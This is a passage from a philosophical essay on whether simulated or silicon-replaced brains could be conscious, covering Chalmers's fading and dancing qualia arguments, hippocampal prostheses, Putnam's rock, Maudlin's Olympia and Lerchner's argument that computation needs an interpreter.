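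One engineer repairs the power plant by replacing its cracked shaft, after which steam turns the generator and the town has electricity. Another measures every part of the broken plant, corrects the crack in a computer model and runs the model, which leaves the town without electricity. Although both use the same information, only the repair restores the plant's ability to drive current through a wire.

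A fully repaired brain would have everything it had before, including living neurons and chemical messengers, so it would have whatever a mind requires. Searle could accept that it would think, because it would have the causal powers he says thinking requires. A simulation of the brain would have the brain's mind only if computational sufficiency is also true. A repair that replaced many neurons with electronic parts would fall between these two cases, and the mind might or might not survive it.

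Supporters of simulation sometimes build the extra premise into their description of the brain. Carboncopies' *How a Simulation of a Person's Mind Can Still Think*, an opinion piece from an organization interested in brain emulation, makes the same point as Dennett about effects outside a simulation. A simulated fire could control an infrared lamp that gives off real heat, and a simulated brain could recognize real faces. But the heat comes from the lamp. To get from recognizing faces to feeling, Carboncopies assumes that consciousness is physically an arrangement of electrical spikes, which transistors could also produce. If that is true, the computer needs no further equipment, but repairing the original brain does not require that assumption about what consciousness is.

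Repair, however, is the harder engineering problem. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* lists swelling, lack of oxygen, changes in metabolism and the injury that returning blood can cause among the threats to a preserved brain. A repair would have to reverse such damage, and any chemical fixation, in the tissue itself, whereas a scan would only need the damage to leave enough evidence of the brain's earlier state. Someone who doubts that computation is enough for a mind could therefore have good reason to preserve a brain for repair but see no point in scanning it.

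## Replacing parts of a brain with computing devices

If the turbine in a 500-megawatt power plant breaks, a simulated turbine cannot take its place. Delivering 500 megawatts at 3,000 revolutions a minute takes about 1.6 million newton-meters of torque, or twisting force, on the generator's shaft, which a program can calculate but cannot apply. Engineers could use the program to control a huge electric motor, but the motor would then be doing the turbine's work, and it would use more electricity than the plant produced.

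The logic of the plant's safety system is easier to replace. A microchip can do the work of the old relays as long as it receives the pressure reading and can signal the valve. Engineers might be able to replace a neuron in the same way if it contributes only signals to its neighbors. If it contributes anything else, the replacement has to supply that too.

The two cases also differ in what the whole machine has to provide. The plant has to supply current, but if Dennett is right that a brain's contribution to its body is control, a computer with electrodes and a supply of hormones might do everything the body needs, though this wouldn't settle what experience requires.

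### What a neuron gives its neighbors

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines a silicon chip that could take over a neuron's signaling to its neighbors. Sensors convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates a response, and other devices convert the response back into electrical and chemical signals. When chips have replaced two neighboring neurons, engineers can remove the devices between the chips and connect them digitally, so the replacement needs real chemicals only where chips border living tissue.

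Neurons also affect one another in less orderly ways. Ned Block points to chemical messengers that spread slowly through the fluid between cells, and to gap junctions, openings that let many kinds of molecules pass directly between neurons. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, add nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside them. Blood flow also matters, as do glial cells, which support neurons and influence what they do.

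*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) argues that evolution has made the brain's metabolism and information processing inseparable. ATP, for example, supplies neurons with energy and also carries signals between them. Cao counts changes inside a neuron as part of its output because they alter how it will respond later. A single branch of a neuron can also fire and release messengers locally with little or no effect on the main body of the cell, so a chip that copied only the cell's main impulses would miss some of its signals.

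Electrical fields raise a further difficulty. Large groups of neurons produce rhythms that an EEG can detect, partly through movements of ions too weak to trigger an impulse. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, suspects these rhythms matter for experience. He describes an experiment in which researchers showed fruit flies two objects flickering at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger object, and their brain activity matched its flicker. When the researchers made the smaller object more interesting by activating a reward circuit, a faster rhythm in the flies' brains synchronized with that object's flicker.

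The experiment links the rhythm to attention, but it does not show that the electrical field does anything beyond what the neurons' signals do. Block has also asked why, if such rhythms matter so much to our experience, flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

Any effect that changes what neighboring cells do is one more output for engineers to reproduce. They could equip a chip to release nitric oxide or generate a field, though each addition would make the chip harder to build. But if the chemistry or the field contributes to experience without changing what the neighbors do, testing how the neighbors respond would never reveal that a chip lacked this contribution. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, allows for this possibility, saying that a device could copy all the brain's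 electrical signaling and still miss part of the experience.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two objections to electronic brains. The first is that computers cannot match what living tissue does, and the second is that they could match it and still feel nothing. He suggests reading Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view and Searle the second. Chalmers's arguments about replacing neurons target the second.

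### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, "qualia". Chalmers argues that these qualities depend only on the brain's causal organization. He supposes the opposite and tries to show that it has unbelievable consequences. His example is a person at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a shouting crowd and has a throbbing headache.

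| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Suppose that a silicon system with the same organization as this person's brain feels nothing. | The laws of nature allow such a system. |
| Replace the person's neurons with chips, one at a time, until only chips remain. | Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so organization and behavior stay the same. |
| Somewhere along the way, experience either stops suddenly or fades. | It cannot end in any other way. |
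| It does not stop suddenly. | Replacing one neuron cannot make the difference between vivid experience and none. |
| It does not fade. | A rational, conscious person cannot be completely wrong about what they are experiencing. |
| The silicon system therefore has experiences after all. | Nothing further. |

The argument depends most on the claim that experience does not fade. Chalmers calls the person halfway through the series Joe. If experience fades, Joe may see only a tepid pink and feel the mildest twinge in his head. Yet he still talks about bright red uniforms and complains of a terrible headache, because his brain has the same organization as before. If judgments depend only on how the brain functions, he even judges that his experiences are vivid.

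People are sometimes badly wrong about their experience. For example, some blind patients insist they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. Block objects that Joe's introspection is plainly failing, since it gives him false beliefs about what he feels. Saying it works well because his brain's organization is normal assumes that only organization matters. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) finds the objection understandable but expects that someone could repair the argument, because Joe's situation is so bizarre.

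Chalmers accepts that fading qualia are logically possible and argues only that they are very unlikely in the actual world. Someone already convinced that experience needs living cells could accept Joe's strange condition as a consequence of that view.

### Searle's shrinking experience

Searle imagined a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As surgeons put more silicon into a patient's brain, the patient's experience shrinks, but outward behavior stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

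Unlike Joe, this patient knows the truth but can't express it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could be producing the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they would normally do, and Searle would not say that the chips are having the new thoughts. This is a good reply even on Searle's own terms, because he holds that neurons cause mental states. Searle could instead say that the patient goes blind without realizing it, but the patient would then be as mistaken as Joe.

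Searle also considers the possibility that the chips would paralyze the patient or otherwise impair the brain. The argument does not apply to such a failed replacement, because it covers only chips that preserve the brain's organization.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open whether a silicon brain would have the same experiences as a living one. It might see blue where the original sees red, and people with partly replaced brains might see intermediate colors without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences are. Chalmers addresses this possibility with a second argument.

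Suppose a silicon brain sees blue where a woman sees red, and engineers replace her brain with silicon 10 percent at a time. The experience must differ noticeably between at least one stage and the next, because ten unnoticeable changes would not lead from red to blue. So replacing a tenth of the brain or less can change the color a person sees.

Engineers now build the silicon circuit that makes this difference and install it in the woman's head as a backup for the matching neurons. A switch connects either the neurons or the silicon to the rest of her brain. When she looks at an apple, she sees red if the neurons are connected and blue if the silicon is. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the colors "dance", but she notices no change because the neurons and the silicon send the same signals. Chalmers thinks it absurd that a rational person who is paying attention could fail to notice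 such a change, and concludes that the silicon circuit does not alter the color.

The argument assumes that people can notice large changes in their experience as they happen. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that they could in this case. He does not find it absurd that introspection would miss a real difference if the front of the brain receives exactly the same information from either circuit. Noticing a difference requires some change in how the brain functions, and the thought experiment rules out any such change.

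Chalmers says that if someone performed the experiment on him, he would report a constant red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But the replacement circuit leaves his speech as it was, so people who think the color would really change also expect him to report a constant red, and his report should not change anyone's mind.

Chalmers also gives an argument that does not depend on reports. Molecules in a living brain are constantly moving and changing while its cells keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such physical details, the colors everyone sees might change all the time. He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should matter when these everyday changes do not. A biological naturalist could answer that ordinary turnover replaces living material with more living material, which preserves whatever process experience needs. This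 answer is less convincing because no one has identified that process.

The argument also has exceptions, which Chalmers considers minor. It does not rule out tiny differences in color that nobody could notice, and it does not apply directly to a silicon brain that runs much faster or slower than a living one. In 1995 he considered the dancing qualia argument the stronger of his two, but according to Mogensen he has since come to prefer the fading qualia argument.

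### Mogensen's way out

Mogensen questions the assumption that experience must either fade or stop suddenly. Many words have no exact boundary, and "brain" may be one of them. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, as water is H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is a pattern of brain activity.

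Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, bit by bit. At some point it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anybody else. Likewise, it is indeterminate whether Joe is having the original, vivid experience of the game, but he is definitely not having a faded one or any other. So nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about what they feel.

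Some philosophers think words like "brain" have exact boundaries, but that nobody can know where they are. Vivid experience would then stop when one particular neuron was replaced. Mogensen argues that even this would not be absurd. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left to read. The physical basis of an experience might similarly weaken while the colors the person seems to see stay just as bright.

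The order of replacement poses a problem for this account. If engineers first replaced all the neurons that handle vision and left the rest alone, one would expect the person to lose sight but keep the headache, and to be completely mistaken about being able to see. Mogensen avoids this by also assuming neural holism, the view that the part of a brain pattern behind a headache is conscious only as part of a larger pattern that combines information from across the brain. Replacing the visual neurons then affects the status of the whole pattern instead of simply removing sight from it.

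Oddly, on Mogensen's account, a perfect replacement for part of a brain could threaten the rest of a person's experience more than the loss of the same tissue would. When a stroke destroys someone's visual cortex, the remaining neurons form a pattern without vision, so the person can still have a headache. But if working chips replace the visual cortex, they become part of the larger pattern, and it may be indeterminate whether the person feels a headache at all.

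Holism is controversial, but Chalmers himself accepts a version of it. People who reject it often hold that activity in a small region at the back of the brain can produce a visual experience on its own. The person might be unable to report such an experience, so this view casts doubt on the fading argument's assumption that people are generally right about what they feel. Mogensen therefore gives biological naturalists a consistent way to resist the argument, but no reason to believe that a pattern must be brain activity to be conscious.

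### Whether a perfect replacement is possible

Both of Chalmers's arguments require chips that do exactly what neurons do. Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes little sense, because two systems can only be more or less alike in what they do. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two chips might be slightly out of step. As engineers replaced more neurons, these differences would accumulate and affect behavior. Experience might then change too, and nobody could argue that the brain still worked in exactly the same way.

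Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers answers this by extending his point about noise in the brain. Chalmers argues that a chip is as good as the neuron it replaces if its responses stay within the neuron's normal range of variation. Godfrey-Smith replies that a neuron's activity also changes the neuron itself, so a chip could match the neuron on any single occasion and still gradually diverge from what the neuron would have become.

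Pober and Schwitzgebel think only another biological neuron could match a neuron closely enough to replace it. Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. A chip small and fast enough to simulate a whole neuron in this much detail may be physically impossible.

Chalmers replies that the argument only needs the replacement to be possible in principle. It would not matter if surgeons never learned to do it, or if the chips were too big to fit inside a skull. But if the laws of nature rule out a silicon neuron altogether, he says, then no silicon system has the same organization as a brain, and his principle that systems with the same organization have the same experiences is unaffected.

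That defense saves the principle but makes it much less useful to people who think computers can have minds. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with it. If only living tissue can have a brain's organization, the principle could be true even if no computer is ever conscious by having that organization.

A supporter could instead defend an approximate version. If chips changed the timing of someone's speech by a few milliseconds but removed all their experience, that person would be almost as badly mistaken as Joe. This version works only if the remaining differences are small, and Godfrey-Smith's point about drift is a reason to doubt they would stay small. But brains also drift as people age and learn, and people remain conscious.

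The objection concerns copying a human brain precisely, so it also leaves open whether something very different could be conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept the objection but still think consciousness probably occurs in other materials, for example in some forms of life on other planets.

### Devices that already stand in for neurons

Electronic devices already do some of the nervous system's work. A cochlear implant has a microphone, a processor that separates sound into frequency bands, and a row of electrodes in the inner ear. The electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve directly, bypassing the damaged hair cells that would normally convert vibrations into nerve signals. Many deaf people can follow speech with an implant. This shows that hearing does not require working hair cells, but the implant still depends on a living auditory nerve and brain.

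Hippocampal memory prostheses work inside the brain. The hippocampus helps form new memories, and signals pass through it from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. According to *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, such a prosthesis consists of a recorder, a processor and a stimulator. It is designed to reproduce the brain's own firing patterns, whereas ordinary deep brain stimulation usually delivers a fixed train of pulses.

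An early version bridged damaged tissue in rats. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, researchers used chemicals to damage the connections between CA3 and CA1. Electrodes recorded the impulses arriving from CA3, a chip predicted how CA1 would normally have responded, and other electrodes stimulated CA1 to match. Rats with the chip succeeded on more than 90 percent of trials in a memory task, compared with less than 50 percent for damaged rats without it. The chip's model included the effects of incoming impulses, the after-effects of each outgoing impulse, random noise and the threshold for firing, but not the rest of the cells' chemistry.

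*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes another experiment, in which researchers took firing patterns from trained rats and used them to stimulate the hippocampus of rats that had never faced such long or variable delays in the task. The recipients remembered better, so at least for a simple task, a useful firing pattern can come from another animal's brain.

The human evidence is more limited. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, describes a test in eight people with epilepsy in which the same kind of model accurately predicted CA1's impulses from CA3's activity. The review reports memory improvements of 35 to 37 percent in the first human trials, but the groups were small and larger trials are still needed.

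*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* describes a later design that used fixed stimulation patterns for particular kinds of pictures. The researchers compared memory with and without stimulation for each combination of patient and picture category. Performance changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one.

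The devices used in humans stimulated a hippocampus that was still in place. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* argues that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus and related areas, not only bypass damage. In 2026, *Advances in neuroprostheses* still called the field "largely exploratory".

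The same review describes a circuit in which Gerasimova and colleagues connected two electronic neurons through a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. Each electronic neuron was an oscillator built to follow a simplified equation for how neurons fire. Signals from the circuit produced electrical responses in living tissue. Electronic neurons can therefore drive living ones, but producing a response is much easier than doing everything a particular neuron did.

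### Why a working implant does not settle the matter

The rats' success supports one assumption of the replacement arguments, that the timing of impulses can be enough for some of what one brain region does for another. Cao doubts that anyone could copy a whole brain in another material, but is more optimistic about narrow abilities like this one because they depend on fewer properties of the tissue.

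The success of small brain implants is not evidence about whether a fully electronic brain would be conscious. Searle would expect a patient with a small implant to remain conscious because nearly all of the brain is still alive, and a functionalist would expect the same. They disagree about a brain made only of chips, which nobody has built. Similarly, engineers could replace all of a power plant's controls with microchips without interrupting the supply of electricity, but they could not replace its generator with microchips.

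Replacing more of the brain would not necessarily help settle whether chips can preserve experience. Chips that preserved all of a patient's behavior would also preserve what the patient says about being conscious, whether or not it was still true. If patients with a certain implant reported that their vision had become faint, that would show that the implant had changed how the brain worked, but not whether a better implant would have preserved their experience.

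### From many chips to one computer

A complete replacement would leave billions of chips in a person's head. Each would act on its neighbors through its own connections, and many would be active at once. In a conventional computer simulating the same brain, a simulated neuron would change only when a processor updated the numbers that represent it.

Chalmers tries to extend his argument to this case. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These people gradually take over one another's work, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person does everything, much like the man in the Chinese Room. Chalmers concludes that if the causal organization survives this process, even as marks on paper, the system has experiences, although the person doing the work does not share them.

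Whether it does survive is the question Beisbart raised about computers. In the network of chips, one device directly changes the next, but after the jobs have merged, every influence passes through the same worker or processor. The person's reports could stay the same during the merging, so Chalmers could again ask how someone could lose all experience without noticing. But the answer would need its own defense, because merging rearranges the causes inside the system, while replacing a neuron with a matching chip was supposed to preserve their arrangement.

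If hardware structure determines consciousness, the network of chips might be conscious and the conventional computer might not. Godfrey-Smith thinks that an artificial system might be conscious if it physically had something like the brain's networks and large-scale electrical rhythms, but that modeling these in a program is not enough. Kanai and Ma reply to objections of this kind that if a physical structure matters to consciousness, a proper simulation has to include it. Adding the rhythms to the program would answer Godfrey-Smith's objection only if they mattered to consciousness because of their effects on neurons.

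The two cases also differ in speed. If a computer took an hour to simulate one second of brain activity, surgeons could not connect it in place of living tissue, because its signals would arrive too late. Chalmers suggests imagining a brain slowed down to match, and thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what someone feels. But part-by-part replacement in a living patient would never test such a computer. Even a patient who was still conscious after chips had replaced every neuron would be taking a new risk by letting engineers merge the chips into a single processor.

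## Whether computation depends on an observer

Merging a brain's chips into one processor can preserve the brain's computation only if there is a fact about what the processor computes. Some philosophers deny that there is. A power plant delivers current whether or not anyone describes it, but a voltage in a computer counts as a 1 only because engineers decided it should. If every computation depends on such decisions, computation exists only for someone who interprets the machine. That person must already have a mind, so computation could not be what produces minds.

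The objection that computation depends on an observer is more basic than the simulated power plant analogy, which is meant to show only that a simulation lacks something physical, even if the computer runs the right computation. The Chinese Room argument also starts from the premise that the man runs the program. If whether a system runs a program depends on how someone interprets it, computational functionalism fails for brains as well as computers, because a toothache hurts whether or not anyone interprets the patient's neurons.

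### One gate, two functions

Bishop and Nasuto illustrate the objection with a single logic gate, an example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. Suppose the gate belongs to the power plant's safety system. Two gauges each send the gate 5 volts when the pressure is normal and 0 volts when the pressure is too high. The gate outputs 5 volts, which holds the steam valve open, only if both gauges send it 5 volts.

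| First gauge | Second gauge | Gate's output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false: false | true, true: true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true: true | false, false: false |

An engineer who takes 5 volts to mean "true" will say the gate computes AND, because the valve stays open if both gauges are normal. An engineer who takes 0 volts to mean "true" will say it computes OR, because the valve closes if either gauge shows danger. Nothing in the gate favors either description, and the two engineers will always agree about what the valve will do.

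Relabeling also has limits. Sixteen functions take two true-or-false inputs to one true-or-false output, and this gate can compute only eight of them, even if an engineer chooses the labels separately for each of the three wires. No choice of labels turns it into the XOR gate in Kanai and Ma's two-variable machine, because XOR gives one output for two of the four input pairs and the other output for the remaining two, whereas this gate always gives one pair a different output from the other three. Bishop and Nasuto accept that a more complex system fits fewer functions, but hold that its function still depends on a convention about voltages.

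### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam avoided such limits by letting the interpreter group a system's states in any way. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), two decades after he proposed defining pain by a machine table, he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving among them. An open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach.

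Consider a traffic light that changes from green to yellow, from yellow to red and from red back to green. A rock lies in the sun for six minutes. It warms up and its atoms move about, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states in the six minutes r1 to r6. The interpreter now writes a key:

green = r1 or r4

yellow = r2 or r5

red = r3 or r6

| Minute | Rock's state | As a traffic light | As a valve |
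|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | green | closed |
| 2 | r2 | yellow | opening |
| 3 | r3 | red | open |
| 4 | r4 | green | open |
| 5 | r5 | yellow | open |
| 6 | r6 | red | open |

Throughout the six minutes, a "green" state of the rock leads to a "yellow" one, "yellow" leads to "red", and "red" leads to "green". Putnam argued that these changes are not coincidences, because the rock's complete state in one minute, together with the influences on it, causes its state in the next. Under the different key in the last column, the same rock is a valve that opens once and stays open. With more moments and a longer key, the rock could go through the states of a brain during a toothache.

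Bishop turned this result into an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies". If the right computation is enough for consciousness, and any object carries out any computation for a limited time, then rocks, clouds and rivers have every kind of experience. Bishop and Nasuto think this is absurd and conclude that computation is not enough for consciousness.

A rock cannot implement a machine with inputs and outputs, because it does not produce the right outputs. But Putnam thought that any system with the right behavior could be interpreted as having any inner states. Having the right inner organization would then require only the right behavior, so functionalism "would imply behaviourism", in a remark that Bishop and Nasuto quote.

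In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, which required the right causal relations among a program's states, might exclude the wall. But he thought the deeper problem was that physics contains masses and charges but no symbols, so nothing is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one.

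### What the rock would have done

In his 1996 reply to Putnam, Chalmers pointed out that the key covers only what the rock actually did. If a technician resets a real traffic light to red, it goes on to green. But if a cloud had passed over in the third minute, the rock would have been in a cooler state that the key doesn't mention, and the key wouldn't determine whether the next state counted as green. Chalmers therefore requires that, to implement a computation, a system must be disposed to make the right transitions even from states and for inputs that never occur.

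He went on to show that this excludes less than one might expect. Suppose the rock contains a steady clock, such as a decaying radioactive mineral, and a part that stays in whichever of three positions it starts in, like a dial. The interpreter lets one position stand for a light that starts at green, another for one that starts at yellow, and the third for one that starts at red. The clock keeps going in any weather, so the rock makes the right transitions from every starting state. Any object with a clock and a suitable dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Adding a part that records all past inputs allows a similar interpretation for automata with inputs.

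Chalmers concluded that a single overall state is too simple to capture what a computer or a brain does. His combinatorial-state automaton therefore gives each part of a system its own state and makes those states depend on one another. The rock doesn't meet this requirement because its dial never affects its clock. To run WordStar, the wall would need one group of molecules for the cursor and others for the letters, and moving the cursor would have to change where the next letter went. Nobody has reason to think a wall contains such groups.

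Kanai and Ma's machine, which has two variables, x and y, and an input, shows how demanding this is. The three values can occur in eight combinations, and each combination could lead to any of four next states, so there are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible rule tables. An interpreter may choose which part counts as x and which physical value counts as 1 for x, for y and for the input. With those choices, at most 16 of the tables can be made to match the machine's. A table picked at random therefore has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching under some labeling, and the chance gets much smaller as the number of parts grows.

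The calculation assumes that the parts stay the same from one moment to the next. If an interpreter may choose a different scattering of molecules to be the cursor at every moment, keys like Putnam's become possible again. Chalmers's suggestion that each part's state must have its own distinct region prevents this. But it may also exclude an ordinary computer, which can move a simulated neuron's value around its memory, as Beisbart observed. Anyone who thinks a simulation on an ordinary computer could be conscious needs a rule that allows the moving value but not the changing molecules. One relevant difference is that the computer stores the value's address and uses it to find the value again, whereas only the interpreter's key connects one scattering of molecules with the next.

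### Olympia's idle machinery

Tim Maudlin had already argued, in "Computation and Consciousness" (1989), that requiring the right responses to inputs that never occur causes trouble for anyone who thinks computation produces experience. He described machines made of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for one symbol and an empty one for another. When one of these machines runs a program that is supposed to produce a toothache, it goes through a fixed series of steps on a particular input. Maudlin therefore imagined a simpler machine, Olympia, which moves along a row of troughs and changes the water in each one as the recorded series requires. By itself, Olympia is much like a playback device, because it would do the same thing whatever the input.

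Maudlin then attached copies of the original machine to Olympia, ready to take over if the input ever differed from the recorded one. The combined machine responds correctly to every input, but the copies never move when it receives the recorded one. If the linkages to the copies have rusted, the machine does not implement the program until someone oils them. It is hard to believe that oiling machinery that never moves could cause an experience such as a toothache. Maudlin assumed that two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it, and concluded that experience cannot depend on running a computation.

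His assumption is plausible because many other effects work this way. A backup generator that never starts makes a hospital's electricity supply more reliable but doesn't add to the current in its lights. The idle voltage clamp in Gidon and colleagues' simulation raised the same difficulty.

In 2008 Colin Klein proposed a solution based on dispositions, such as the disposition of glass to break when something hits it. A transistor has a disposition to pass current when its control voltage is high. On Klein's account, a machine runs a program on a given input when its working parts exercise the right dispositions, so it doesn't need equipment for other inputs. Oiling Olympia's copies or letting them rust therefore makes no difference. In 2015 he added that Olympia has a different architecture from the original machine. He likened a device that merely reproduces a preset series of changes to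 what Turing called an o-machine, which gets some of its steps from an outside source instead of computing them.

This is a good answer to the problem of idle copies, and it resembles Kanai and Ma's rule that only parts at work in the actual run count. But it weakens the definition of implementation, since a machine can now count as running a program on one input even if it would go wrong on others. Dispositions also still depend partly on what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose a switch stays open throughout a run, and someone glues it open beforehand. The glue changes none of the currents, but the switch can no longer close. If gluing enough switches would end the computation, a functionalist has to say that it could also end the pain. That is odd, but less odd than a toothache that depends on oil, because the glue changes parts that help to control the current.

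### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, dated March 2026, Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues for Searle's deeper point by asking where computational states come from. He starts from the standard definition of implementation. A machine changes from a physical state p to another, p′, while a computation goes from an abstract state A to another, A′. The machine implements the computation if some mapping f connects them:

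f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

The physical states are in the machine, but Lerchner denies that the abstract states and the mapping are. He thinks an abstract state is a concept, and that forming one requires experience. For example, someone acquires the concept of red by encountering many red things and extracting what those experiences have in common. A program can find a cluster in its data and store the cluster's center, but he does not count that as a concept if the program has no experience of red. In his view, the mapping assigns physical states to concepts arbitrarily, so somebody has to make it. He calls that agent the mapmaker, because "observer" suggests someone who only watches.

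Lerchner accepts that physics can produce stable states, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts, and he calls this discretization. He uses "alphabetization" for the further step of treating a range of physical states as one symbol from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, and holds that only a mapmaker can take this step. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol.

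Functionalists hold that physical processes carry out computations and that the right computations produce consciousness. Lerchner reverses this order. He argues that physical processes produce consciousness, and that conscious beings must form concepts before they can assign symbols to them and build machines that compute. On his view, a more complicated program would not make a computer conscious, because any program depends on a conscious being to assign its symbols. He believes this settles the question without a complete theory of consciousness.

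Lerchner also does not think a robot body or a different kind of chip would help. A robot's sensors turn heat or light into voltages, a converter turns those into numbers, and the program works only on the numbers. Lerchner compares this to a weather model connected to live instruments, which receives data about the atmosphere but does not become an atmosphere. Analog chips use continuous quantities, but he says that once an engineer identifies a charge as a "readout", a mapmaker has already alphabetized it.

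Lerchner allows that engineers might build a conscious non-biological system by giving it the physical dynamics that experience requires, whatever those are. It would be conscious because of its physical constitution, not its program. His view is therefore compatible with substrate independence if the term means only that a mind does not require living neurons. He uses the term for the stronger view that software alone is enough, which he rejects.

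Much of Lerchner's argument depends on how he defines a concept. If having a concept requires experience, no machine without experience has concepts, but a functionalist has no reason to accept that definition. Even if only a conscious being can name a computation, the computation may have been going on before anyone named it. Animals digested food for hundreds of millions of years before anyone had a concept of digestion. Lerchner would reply that this projects the scientist's finite set of symbols onto nature. That is a fair description of the rock, because its computation comes entirely from the key used to interpret its states. Whether it also describes a computer depends on whether the computer's own operation groups its voltages into types.

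Lerchner also argues that a symbol's meaning never causes anything in a machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can answer that pain is part of the brain's physical activity and so has physical effects. A functionalist can say the same of a computer by identifying pain with the organized activity of its circuits rather than with a label on a memory cell.

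### Mechanisms that compute

The main alternative is the mechanistic account, which tries to define computation without an interpreter. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activity produces something, as a heart's valves and muscle pump blood. Piccinini holds that a mechanism computes if its function is to process medium-independent states according to a rule. The logic of the plant's safety system qualifies because its job is to turn signals from the gauges into signals for the valve. A rock does not qualify because neither it nor any part of it has the job of turning green into yellow.

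Unlike the safety system, the brain had no designer to give it a function. Marcin Miłkowski answers that natural selection can give a mechanism its function, as it gave kidneys the function of filtering blood before anyone studied them. David Kaplan and Carl Craver add that a computational model of the brain explains how something works only if it maps onto the underlying mechanism. This requirement matters because a model can make good predictions without describing a real computation. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a post about *The Idealized Mind*, goes further and argues that computational models give no evidence that nervous systems compute.

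The mechanistic account also bases alphabetization on how the circuit behaves. If the next transistor responds to 4.8 volts just as it does to 5.0, and differently to 0.2, then the two higher voltages belong to one type, whatever engineers call it.

Lerchner replies to Piccinini with what he calls the melody paradox. A device goes through a sequence of stable voltages. The sequence is a melody under one interpretive key, the same melody backwards under another, and a stream of stock prices under a third. Under a key that groups the voltages more coarsely or more finely, the sequence may be noise. Nothing in the voltages favors any of these readings, so he concludes that grouping a mechanism's states into a finite alphabet still requires a mapmaker.

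The example shows that what a sequence is about depends on a key. It is less convincing about what a mechanism does, because it includes only one sequence. Ma and Kanai make this objection, pointing out that a real computing mechanism has an organized set of possible sequences. If someone changes one voltage in a music player, the later notes might stay the same, shift in pitch or stop, depending on how the device works. Relabeling the notes as prices would not change the result.

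Ma and Kanai also argue that Lerchner treats different kinds of choice as the same. Calling a voltage "1" or "C sharp" is only naming, and no experiment could show that the name is wrong. Choosing which parts of a machine to treat as variables, and which of them to interfere with, also depends on the scientist, but the scientist can get that choice wrong. For example, an engineer might describe the power plant by the colors of its pipes and predict that repainting one would shut the valve. The plant would keep running, and the engineer would have to choose other variables. Once scientists have found variables that pass such tests, Ma and Kanai think the machine's own responses can determine the level of detail at which to describe it.

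Lerchner's paper also responds to this, arguing that calling something a "hidden state" or a "readout" already applies a label. Ma and Kanai expect a supporter of this view to add that choosing a set of permitted interventions is choosing an alphabet. They reply that, unlike names, predictions about interventions can fail. Theirs is the stronger position, because a description that experiments can refute must depend on something in the machine, even though a person had to write it. However, Ma and Kanai do not claim to have shown that real computation is enough for a mind.

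Another published criticism is that Lerchner's argument is circular. Bishop and Nasuto, who defend him, attribute this criticism to Seraphina (2026) and reply that the opposing view is the circular one. They rely on Ganesh (2026), who argues that the supposed evidence of consciousness in different materials is not evidence, because people classify a machine as conscious only by first assuming that the right computation is enough for consciousness. This is a sound warning about the evidence, but it does not show that Lerchner's own argument avoids circularity.

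### Whether mechanisms still need an interpreter

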